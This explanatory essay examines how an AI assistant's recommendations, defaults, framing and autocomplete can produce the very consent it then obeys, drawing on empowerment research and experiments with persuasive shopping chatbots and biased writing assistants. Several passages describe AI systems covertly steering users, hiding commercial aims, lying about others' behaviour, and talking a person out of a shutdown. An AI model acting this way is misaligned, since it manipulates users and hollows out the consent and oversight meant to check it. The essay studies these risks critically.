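# Consent produced by an AI assistant's own suggestions and framing

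## How an assistant can end up obeying its own suggestion

An AI assistant can advise a person, by informing them, recommending something or setting out options, and then carry out what the person chooses. In between, the person consents, which permits the assistant to do something it otherwise would not be allowed to do. If the assistant's own advice produced that consent, it is hard to say how much the consent adds to the advice. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, and discussions of it draw on much older arguments about consent in ethics, medicine and law.

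Suppose a saver, Mara, asks her assistant what to do with £20,000. The assistant recommends a five-year account that pays a fixed 4.5% a year and allows no withdrawals. Mara says yes, and the assistant moves the money. After five years, she would have about £820 more than with an easy-access account paying 3.8%, if that rate also held. Sensible people would disagree about whether the extra money is worth five years without access to her savings, so the outcome alone cannot show whether the assistant acted rightly.

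Some products already both make suggestions and act on them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent, launched in the United States in September 2026, that makes suggestions unprompted, remembers what matters to its user, asks before it buys anything and then completes the purchase. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a likely path in which a consumer begins by asking an application about a product, and over time the same application compares the options, recommends one and completes the steps.

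### Consent and deference

Consent changes what someone else may do. According to The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer*, taking a person's money is theft unless they consent, in which case it is an investment or a gift. Mara owns the £20,000, so everyone else, including the company that runs her assistant, has a duty to leave it alone. Her consent lifts that duty for one transfer only. It does not excuse a careless recommendation, just as a surgeon whose patient has agreed to either of two operations still owes the patient the better one.

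Saying yes does not always give permission. The Ethics Centre mentions people who agree while drunk, held at gunpoint, ill-informed or mistaken. Consent that does give permission is called valid, and its conditions include understanding and freedom from control by others.

A deferential assistant acts on Mara's request because she made it, even where its other goals favour something else. It may have reason to wait before moving her money, such as a forecast of higher rates in the spring or, in some designs, a goal of keeping her options open, but it still moves the money when she asks.

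AI companies deliberately design assistants to follow instructions and respect users' choices. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for how its models should behave, describes a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when OpenAI, outside developers and users want different things. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted by the news site The Decoder, asks Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them."

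People have good reasons to want such an assistant. Mara knows how safe her job is and whether she hopes to buy a flat, while the assistant has only the information she has given it. The money is hers, so she is entitled to make mistakes with it. An assistant that overruled her whenever it judged another choice better would also be far more alarming than one that occasionally carried out a poor decision.

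Survey answers suggest that people place some value on being asked. Mills reports a survey of 5,026 UK adults in which 36% would definitely or probably use an AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations. The figure was 30% for an AI that could also act but asked permission each time, and 20% for one that acted alone on goals set in advance. People seem especially protective of their savings. Ingham (2026), in *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*, reports a September 2026 survey of 2,000 UK consumers by the research company Attest. It found that 41% were willing to let an AI cancel unused subscriptions without asking each time, but only 17% were willing to let it move their savings for a better rate. Many respondents had never tried such products, but their answers fit the common intuition that people want the final say in a decision like Mara's.

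### The circle in four steps

In the first step, before Mara has asked for anything in particular, the assistant selects and describes the options. The market has many savings accounts, but Mara hears about one, or perhaps three. Mills notes that an AI interface may decide which providers are visible, which products it compares, how it explains the trade-offs, what defaults it uses and when it acts. It may also narrow the options before the consumer sees them. If the assistant never mentions splitting the money between two accounts, or paying down Mara's credit card first, nothing prompts her to consider either.

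In the second step, Mara forms a request. She started the conversation with £20,000, a vague feeling that it should earn more, and no opinion about five-year accounts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology and economics in which people often form a preference on the spot from comparisons and cues in the situation. On this view, Mara's wish for a five-year account formed during the conversation, and the assistant supplied many of the comparisons and cues behind it.

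In the third step, the assistant reads Mara's request as an independent instruction. "Yes, do that" comes from the user, and users are entitled to give instructions. If the assistant ranks instructions only by who sent them, it cannot tell that she is repeating what it proposed a minute earlier. Her reply also doesn't specify an amount or a date, and OpenAI expects agents to fill in unstated details while keeping side effects under control. The assistant therefore chooses some of the details of what it carries out on Mara's authority. This is circular deference, meaning deference to a request that the assistant's own recommendation, default or persuasion produced.

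In the fourth step, the assistant moves the money and records the request as Mara's preference, perhaps as "prefers long fixed terms." Meta advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, which is useful for remembering a dinner guest's allergy but riskier here. When Mara receives a bonus next spring, the assistant consults its note, recommends another long fixed account, and can accurately tell her that this matches her recorded preferences. The note omits where the preference came from, the one fact that would help anyone judge it.

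The note also makes it easy to confuse what Mara likes with what she has authorized. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, distinguishes how well a product fits a user's preferences from the furthest step the agent may appropriately take without asking. It identifies high fit with low permission as the dangerous combination. Even if Mara does like long fixed terms, that would not permit the assistant to lock up her bonus without asking.

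The note may become true over time. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. The effect occurs most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain, and Mara's were both. A year later, she may sincerely say that a five-year account is just what she wanted, but her satisfaction will be poor evidence of what she wanted before the assistant spoke.

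Requiring explicit approval does not break the circle. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, sorts delegation to AI agents into four levels. At the most autonomous level, the agent compares, books and pays across several services in one run, and at the most cautious, it prepares everything but completes nothing until the user says yes. Mara had that safeguard, but her yes is one of the steps that form the circle. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how earlier exchanges with a chatbot can constrain later ones, makes the related point that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give a person control over the action it leads to.

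### Four routes of influence

Mara's assistant could have led her to say yes in several ways, and she can examine some more easily than others. The plainest is a recommendation, where the assistant tells her that it would choose the five-year account. She knows that this is advice and can give it less weight, though she may not know what the assistant passed over to reach it.

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Suppose the transfer form appears with £20,000 already in the amount box. Mara could change it to £12,000 and keep the rest easy to access, but if she doesn't, she will transfer the full amount. She may never notice that the amount was a separate decision.

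Describing the same options differently can change which one a person chooses, which is called a framing effect. For example, the assistant can tell Mara that she would gain about £820 by fixing the rate, or that she would lose the same amount by keeping the money accessible. Kanwal and Tran recall the classic demonstration by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky: people favour a medical treatment more when its chances are described in terms of survival rather than mortality, although the probabilities match.

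The assistant can also argue for its suggestion. When Mara mentions that her boiler is old, it replies that her salary would cover a new one and that people tend to spend savings they can easily reach. She can check the first claim against her payslip and ask for evidence for the second, so an argument gives her more to test than a prefilled box does. But if the assistant has a fluent answer to every doubt, she may run out of patience and give in.

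*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), an article on social robots and informed consent, uses the term "hidden influence" for cases where people think their behaviour comes from within when something outside prompted it. The prefilled amount and the choice between "gain" and "lose" fit that description better than an open recommendation does. Real conversations mix these routes, and a single message to Mara could use all of them.

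### Why influence alone cannot be the fault

*Knowledge Isn't Power* concludes that when a system funnels people towards a particular decision, "it cannot be consent if the decision was not truly theirs to begin with," however well informed they are. As a conditional, this is hard to dispute, but it depends on what "truly theirs" means. If a decision stops being Mara's once somebody else's words have changed it, then no one consents to an operation that a doctor recommended or a plan that an accountant drew up.

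Suppose Mara had first asked to leave the £20,000 in a current account that pays nothing, then changed her mind when the assistant pointed out the interest she was giving up. The assistant influenced her second request, which is better than her first. A rule against acting on influenced requests would be perverse, because the assistant could then carry out Mara's wishes only where its advice had not changed them.

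Staying silent would not solve the problem either. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people what they prefer already helps to form the preference, so even a bare "What would you like to do?" has some effect. Saying nothing can also leave people with a poor default. Mills counts £300 billion in low-interest accounts in the UK and sees AI agents as one remedy for the inertia that keeps people from better products. Kanwal and Tran add that some institutions shape preferences deliberately and with wide approval, such as schools that teach tolerance and public health campaigns that discourage smoking.

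Formal work on the problem faces the same obstacle. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Even without any influence from the assistant, it is unclear which request has authority. The researchers then suppose that the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. She ends up content, though her earlier self might be horrified.

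Carroll and colleagues model such cases mathematically, letting an AI's actions change the standards by which a person judges those actions. They found that objectionable influence could seem desirable when they changed the story a model described but kept its mathematics the same. So even an exact model of how an assistant changed what someone wants may not be enough to show whether the assistant did anything wrong.

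Sources differ on what separates good advice from bad. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* objects to steering users "with an agenda" but still asks models for critical feedback, which places the fault in the purpose behind the influence. Rida, writing about European law, notes that consent can fail because of mistake or fraud, and that a faulty recommendation can now be the source of the mistake. She argues that the law has to examine how the tool, the interface and the recommendations together produced the decision.

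Mara's answer may show no sign of a bad purpose or a faulty process. Mills warns that a commercial interface can look like neutral help while the system behind it pursues sales. Suppose the bank pays the assistant's developer a fee for every five-year account. The assistant could send Mara exactly the same message, and get the same yes, with or without the fee. Which influenced requests may an assistant still act on, and how could the assistant, Mara, or anyone reading the exchange later tell?

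## What a yes proves when requests override an empowerment goal

Some researchers would give AI assistants the goal of keeping people able to do many different things, an ability they call empowerment. An assistant with this goal doesn't have to work out what Mara wants, and it has a clear reason to hesitate before locking away her savings for five years. If her request overrides that reason, it matters a great deal what the request shows about her wishes, especially when the assistant suggested the idea.

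### Two ways to measure empowerment

The original measure of empowerment comes from information theory. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what the agent later perceives, which is the largest amount of information the actions can transmit to those perceptions. If every action leads to the same result, the capacity is zero. If every action has a predictable result, the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so two results give one bit and four give two.

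Empowerment depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two agents locked in separate rooms. The one with a key has more empowerment, even if it never leaves.

An assistant can try to raise this number without knowing anyone's goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), for example, describes a coding assistant that learns to fill in only the predictable parts of a program. The programmer can then concentrate on the design decisions, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what the program is for.

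The drawback of ignoring goals is that the measure also counts differences nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can offer a person either of two interfaces. One has seven switches that have no bearing on any of the person's four possible goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight possibilities per step and nine bits in total. The other interface lets the person attain any of the four goals but scores only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer the switches and leave every goal out of reach. Mara's equivalent would be a banking app that let her rename and recolour her savings pots as often as she liked but never withdraw anything.

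Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead. For each goal that a person might have, they take the probability that she would attain it if she tried, with a small reduction for delay. They then raise each probability to a power greater than one, add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm. They favour squaring, which gives:

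power in bits = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Each C measures how reliably a person can attain one goal, and squaring it gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. Someone who can choose among four goals and be sure of attaining any of them has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If she could attain each only half the time, the squares would add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and she would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

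The probabilities also allow for human error. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would offer Mara the longest list of accounts it could, while Heitzig and Potham's would stop when a longer list would cause too many mistakes.

Their measure can produce useful help. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a simulated human from its goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

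### Why the assistant resists a locked account

Suppose the assistant's list contains four things that Mara might want from her £20,000 over the next five years: a deposit on a flat, a year of retraining, repairs to her home, or the full return from the fixed-rate account. While the money is accessible and the assistant will follow her instructions, she can have any one of them, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power (ignoring the reduction for delay). Once the transfer locks the money away, only the fixed return is left, so her power falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The extra £820 doesn't change this result, because the measure doesn't depend on how much she values each goal.

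Such an assistant favors waiting, because Mara keeps her 2 bits for as long as it does nothing. Taken to an extreme, it would never let her choose, so that all her choices stayed open. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) gave human pilots of a simulated spacecraft a software copilot. The pilots landed successfully far more often when the copilot's training included an empowerment term. When the researchers gave that term too much weight, however, the copilot similarly tended to override the pilot and hover. The pilot wanted to land, but hovering kept more options open, just as leaving money in an easy-access account does.

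An assistant that would always refuse to lock the money away also reduces Mara's empowerment. The fixed return is not really available to her, so she has three goals to choose from instead of four, or about 1.58 bits instead of 2. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect the empowerment goal itself to make their assistant delay an irreversible action but eventually obey. They also expect the assistant to make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what a command will do.

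Mara might reasonably want something firmer, because it is her money and the length of the assistant's delay depends on its model of her and on several numbers its designers chose. A designer could add a consent override, a rule that a person's stated request or consent takes priority over the assistant's empowerment goal. Once she asks for the five-year account, the assistant no longer counts the loss of 2 bits against that account.

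Heitzig and Potham also sketch the reverse arrangement, in which the assistant helps its user only within limits set by human power. One version permits an action only if it isn't expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. If Mara were the only person in the calculation, this rule could stop her from locking up her savings, however carefully she had thought about it. I expect few savers would accept such a rule from a bank, let alone from an app.

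### How the override becomes circular

The override protects Mara only if her requests contain information that did not come from the assistant. But what the assistant tells her affects what she requests.

An assistant that cared only about empowerment would gain by making sure she never asked for the locked account. It could dwell on her old boiler, recommend easy access and not mention fixed rates, while still obeying every request she made. In a starker example from Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an AI that doesn't want a human to shut it down could disable the button or talk the human out of pressing it, and a rule about obeying commands covers only the first.

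If the assistant has another goal, it can have the opposite incentive. Suppose again that its developer earns a fee for each five-year account. The empowerment goal would normally count heavily against the transfer, but the override stops it from counting once Mara says yes. The assistant then has a strong incentive to get her yes, which it can do by recommending the account. The designers added the override so that Mara could set the empowerment goal aside, but it also lets the assistant set the goal aside by getting her to agree.

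Her power to refuse is a weaker check than it seems, because the assistant also selects the accounts she hears about. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) argues that control over which options are considered can determine the outcome even when someone else can veto the action.

Testing the override before launch may not reveal the problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's own outputs cause this change. A launch test therefore measures something that later conversations will change. Testers who arrive with firm wishes of their own might find that the override works perfectly. But after a year of sound advice about energy bills and insurance, Mara may approve most proposals without much thought. Experiments are needed to measure how far assistants actually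 shift people's choices, but any influence they have can also affect the override.

### The yes as evidence

In an assistance game, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains, a human and a robot both do well when the human's preferences are satisfied, but the robot doesn't know those preferences at the start and has to treat what the human does as evidence of them. Heitzig and Potham deliberately design their robot to form no beliefs about which goals people actually have. The consent override reintroduces that inference, because the usual argument for it is that Mara knows what she wants and reveals it to the assistant through her request.

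In the calculation below, "Mara wants the account" means that she would choose it after an even-handed presentation of the account and its alternatives. There may not always be a fact about what she would choose, but we assume for now that there is, and that before she answers there is a 50% chance that she wants it. The rates below are illustrative.

The assistant might begin with a neutral question, describing the fixed and easy-access accounts in similar terms and asking Mara which she prefers. Suppose 90% of people who want the fixed account choose it, and so do 10% of people who don't, perhaps because they misread something. A yes is then nine times as likely from someone who wants the fixed account as from someone who doesn't. Multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If the starting odds were even, they become 9 to 1, so the probability that Mara wants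 the fixed account is 0.90.

Now suppose the assistant strongly recommends the account, and 95% of people who want it say yes, but so do 60% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability that Mara wants the account is only 0.61, even though she may have typed the same words in both cases.

In a hypothetical group of 200 savers, half want the account. The neutral question produces 100 yeses, 90 of them from people who want it. The recommendation produces 155 yeses, 95 from people who want it and 60 from people who don't. A company that tracked only approvals would see a 55% increase and might conclude that its assistant had become much better at finding suitable products.

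A strong recommendation weakens a no as evidence much less than it weakens a yes. After the strong recommendation, 45 savers say no and five of them want the account, so the probability that a refuser wants it is 0.11, compared with 0.10 after the neutral question. When an assistant pushes hard for an option, a refusal is therefore strong evidence of what someone wants, while an acceptance is weak evidence.

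An assistant's influence can strengthen the evidence if its words help to separate the people who want the account from those who don't, rather than moving both groups towards the same answer. For example, a clear warning that Mara could not withdraw the money for five years might cut the yes-rate among people who don't want the account to 5%, while 95% of those who want it still agree. The likelihood ratio would then rise to 19 and the probability to 0.95.

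The assistant's recommendation could itself be good evidence. Suppose the assistant knows its users well, and 80% of the people to whom it recommends the account want it. The probability that Mara wants the account is then 0.80 before she answers, and her yes to the strong recommendation raises it only to 0.86. The assistant has fairly good grounds for the transfer, but they come almost entirely from its own judgement, which Mara's answer was supposed to check.

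A weak yes may still give permission. Mara is entitled to make choices she would not have made after a more balanced conversation. But anyone who defends the override by saying that she knows best needs her yes to reflect some of that knowledge.

### What asking again can correct

An obvious remedy is to ask Mara whether she is sure. Heitzig and Potham analyse this in a simple model where a person wants the robot to do either A or B. She gives a command, and the robot asks her to confirm it a fixed number of times. If all her answers agree, the robot acts and the game ends; otherwise she starts again. At each step she may accidentally give the wrong answer, and each step of delay slightly reduces the value of getting what she wants.

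With a 10% slip rate and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the robot does best by asking for one confirmation of the command. Their formula gives a discounted chance of success of 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. A second confirmation would catch a few more slips, but the extra time and false alarms would outweigh that benefit. The best number of confirmations can rise and then fall as people become more error-prone, since they also fail to confirm correct commands. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because mistakes don't affect its measure.

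The result depends on the slips being independent. If Mara presses the wrong button one time in ten, she will press it twice in a row only one time in a hundred. Errors caused by a recommendation are not independent. If she said yes because the assistant convinced her that she would waste any money she could reach, she will still believe it when a confirmation box appears ten seconds later, and that belief will lead her to say yes again.

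For each assumption, the table gives the probability that Mara wants the account, again starting from even odds. In the last column, anyone who says yes once is certain to say yes again.

| How the assistant asks | One yes | Two yeses, independent errors | Two yeses, same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Strong recommendation | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Asking for confirmation works very well with the neutral question if errors are independent, as they are in Heitzig and Potham's example with its 10% slip rate. After a strong recommendation, two yeses bring the probability to only 0.71 even if errors are independent, and it would take five to provide as much evidence as one yes to the neutral question. If the recommendation caused both answers, the second yes adds nothing. An assistant that mistook this for the case in Heitzig and Potham's example would record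 that it had double-checked, and would be 99% confident when it should be 61% confident.

Most real confirmations probably fall between these extremes. A night's sleep or a conversation with a friend might weaken the recommendation's effect on the second answer. An immediate "Are you sure?" is unlikely to, unless the assistant also tells Mara something it left out of the recommendation.

### When manipulation raises measured power

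Heitzig and Potham's model takes the set of possible goals as given. Their robot's actions can affect how people later behave, so the model can represent Mara responding to advice. But the power measure sums over all her possible goals, regardless of which ones she holds. If the assistant persuaded her to want the fixed return instead of a flat, her score at that moment would stay the same.

They list a related danger, strategic manipulation of people's beliefs, among the possible side effects of their design. They have in mind beliefs about what other people will do. For example, savers might all leave their money in a sound bank if each expected the others to do so, but rush to withdraw it if they expected a panic. An assistant might keep the bank open and everybody's savings within reach by exaggerating how calm everyone else was.

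They reply that such effects arise only where they increase total human power as the objective measures it, so it is unclear whether the effects are undesirable. This is somewhat persuasive in the bank example, since many savers would be glad afterwards that nobody had panicked. But they might still object to an assistant that had lied to them, and the measure doesn't account for that objection.

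The reply also relies on the measure being right, and the measure depends on how someone draws up the list of goals. Suppose the assistant's list divided "the full fixed return" into eight goals, one for each use Mara might make of the larger sum. She would then have 11 attainable goals before the transfer and eight after it, or about 3.46 bits against 3. Her measured loss from the same transfer would be less than half a bit instead of 2 bits, though nothing about the account or her life had changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can introduce distortion and manipulation, and suggest deriving it directly from the possible states of the world. That would leave less room for arbitrary choices, although somebody would still have to decide how finely to divide those states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that a robot maximising this measure can game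 the choice of goals, and they do not claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself.

Heitzig and Potham propose a partial remedy, a penalty for differences between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. This would discourage the lie about the calm savers, but it would do little to protect Mara, because her assistant can steer her with true statements about interest rates and her boiler.

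Most importantly, the reply applies only to an assistant that pursues human power and nothing else. Such an assistant would have no reason to talk Mara into an account that reduced her power by 2 bits. An assistant that also earned its developer a fee would have a reason, and under the consent override her yes would be enough for the transfer to go ahead. Her measured power would fall, so the defence that manipulation occurs only where power rises would not apply to her case.

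## How far assistants change what people choose and ask for

The savings calculation used invented rates, such as a 60% chance that someone who didn't want the fixed account would agree to it after a strong recommendation. Experiments now provide real rates, although for books, essays and shares rather than savings accounts. In most of them, researchers told an AI which way to steer people and measured how much it influenced them.

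### Recommendation and argument

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 American eBook readers. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, and a person choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

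The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four used a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the neutral version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but gave every book its original description. In the other three, its instructions were to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these versions added "Sponsored" labels and a warning at the start, and another added an instruction to hide what the chatbot was doing.

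| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Kept the book over $1, before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
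| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference, and the gap of 4.4 percentage points could easily be chance. But when the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, most people chose one, and the five models didn't differ reliably in how persuasive they were.

Most people in the persuasion group didn't notice the steering. Even if everyone who reported steering chose a sponsored book, at least 39% of the group chose one without reporting any. The researchers also scored how accurately people could name the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9% with open persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its aim. People who noticed something usually named the right books, so the hard part was suspecting the chatbot at all.

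The labels and warning lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4, so they may have helped moderately. But even with a 15-point reduction, the chatbot would still have sold far more sponsored books than the search page.

The chatbots rarely made false claims. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. They described sponsored books in superlatives almost every time, and often tied them to what the person had said about their tastes. They also disparaged the alternatives, adding caveats or dismissing them in a flat sentence. Conversations with more of this praise and disparagement were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation,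 and some customers who were easier to persuade may also have drawn out more of the sales talk.

If the same pattern holds for savings, a short, accurate and rather dull sentence about easy access may be more worrying in Mara's conversation than the one that praises the five-year account.

### How many choices the steering produced

Some people who chose a sponsored book from the persuasive chatbot would have chosen one anyway. The search group gives an estimate of how many. Out of every 1,000 people, 224 would choose a sponsored book with search and 612 with the persuasive chatbot. Suppose that steering turned nobody away from a sponsored book. The 612 then include all 224, and the other 388 chose a sponsored book because of the steering:

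(61.2 − 22.4) ÷ 61.2 = 0.63

So steering accounts for about 63% of the sponsored choices under persuasion, relative to search. The figure is 60% for the version with labels and 45% for the version where the chatbot hid its aim.

A hard sell can put people off, so the assumption may be wrong. If it is, the true share is higher than 63%. Suppose the hard sell drove 50 of the original 224 to an ordinary book. Only 174 of the 612 would then have chosen a sponsored book anyway, and steering would account for the other 438, or 72%.

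The figures also allow a rough check on the invented rates for Mara, if we treat people who would have chosen a sponsored book with search as the people who wanted one. Under the same assumption, all 224 of them choose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot, and so do 388 of the other 776, which is half. People who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway are thus twice as likely to choose one as people who wouldn't have. The invented rates gave a ratio of about 1.6 for a strong recommendation, so they were somewhat pessimistic. With even odds to start, a ratio of 2 gives a probability of 0.67 that the person wanted what they agreed to.

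This is true of the group as a whole, but nobody can identify the 388 among the 612, because all of them made the same choice in the same way and many would have said that it was their own.

People may also think harder about locking up £20,000 than about choosing an eBook, which would weaken the effect. On the other hand, Salvi and colleagues point out that their sponsored books were random, whereas a real seller could match products to customers, and that their experiment covered a single session, with no time for trust to build. Matching or trust could make the effect stronger.

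### Whether people stand by the choice

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. (They later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid people the retail price, but during the experiment everybody expected a real book.)

Before the debriefing, people in the persuasion group kept their books at least as often as people in the search group. Afterwards, the share of the persuasion group keeping their books fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. About 152 of the 404 people had kept their book, and 26 of them switched to the dollar, while 5 others switched from the dollar to the book. In the search group, 10 of about 133 switched to the dollar and 5 switched the other way.

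The researchers conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The rates cover everyone in each group, including the 39% of the persuasion group who chose an unsponsored book, so they don't show how the people who were steered valued their choice. A clear majority in every group, with or without persuasion, also preferred a dollar to a book, though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

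Even if the conviction was genuine, it would still be a product of the conversation, since a persuasive argument can presumably make people value an option more, as choosing it can. A saver who kept the five-year account after learning about the fee would give her bank better evidence than one who never learned of it, but she would not show that she would have wanted the account if the assistant had presented it neutrally.

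The drop after debriefing was almost the same, at 5.0 points, in the group that had seen "Sponsored" labels and a warning throughout that the chatbot would promote some books. The full explanation still changed some of their minds. Apparently they had read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and had not connected it with the chatbot's praise.

### Words that arrive while a person is writing

This kind of persuasion happens before the person answers, but an assistant can also help write the answer. Suppose Mara types "I'd like to" and the assistant suggests, in grey text, "fix the rate so I'm not tempted to spend it." If she accepts the suggestion with a single keypress, her request will be mostly in the assistant's words.

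Research on this began with essays about public questions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. When the assistant's suggestions favoured one side, people argued for that side twice as often as those who had no AI help. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the assistant's opinion.

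*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing without help.

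On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain all of the shift. Opinions also shifted among the about 30% of people who saw the suggestions but never accepted one.

In the second experiment, researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand so that they could measure how each person's opinions changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of the comparison group did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.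 According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced."

The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the shift may fade. They also don't know why it happens. People may adjust an opinion to fit what they have just written, infer what they think from their own text, or find the AI's points easier to remember.

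Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for an explanation in the writing process. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's session with an opinionated assistant, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then spent much of their effort judging suggestions instead of producing ideas. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly.

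These writers could change anything they disliked, so they felt fully in control. But being able to reject a suggestion is different from coming up with the idea, and it gives writers little protection against an acceptable suggestion that appears before they have thought of their own. Mara has no objection to "so I'm not tempted to spend it", but left to herself she might have written "so I can buy a flat", which would have led to a different account.

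### Drafts and defaults

A draft that stands unless someone changes it works much like a default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed; when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors; and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. The result without a default suggests that the opt-in default lowered agreement and the opt-out default changed little, which the other two results alone could not have shown.

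AI drafts are now a common kind of text that stays as it is unless someone changes it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults about political proposals. Each person rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of three models then wrote its own paragraph from only the rating, only the list or only the person's paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

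People edited the AI's draft only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. Even when the model had received only the rating, so every reason in the paragraph came from the model, people changed fewer than 30% of the drafts. They then preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so laziness doesn't explain the preference. Of those who preferred the AI's version, 52% said it expressed their opinion better.

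Over 10,000 other people then read both kinds of paragraph without knowing who had written them. They judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs to be more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved the paragraphs that did. The average acceptability score for that effect was 35, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

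In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, before editing and again before choosing. The notices changed neither how often people edited nor how often they preferred the AI's version. In another follow-up, the researchers generated several drafts and selected the one they predicted would exaggerate least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version also fell, from 59% to 49%. People liked the confident drafts, which also tended to be more extreme.

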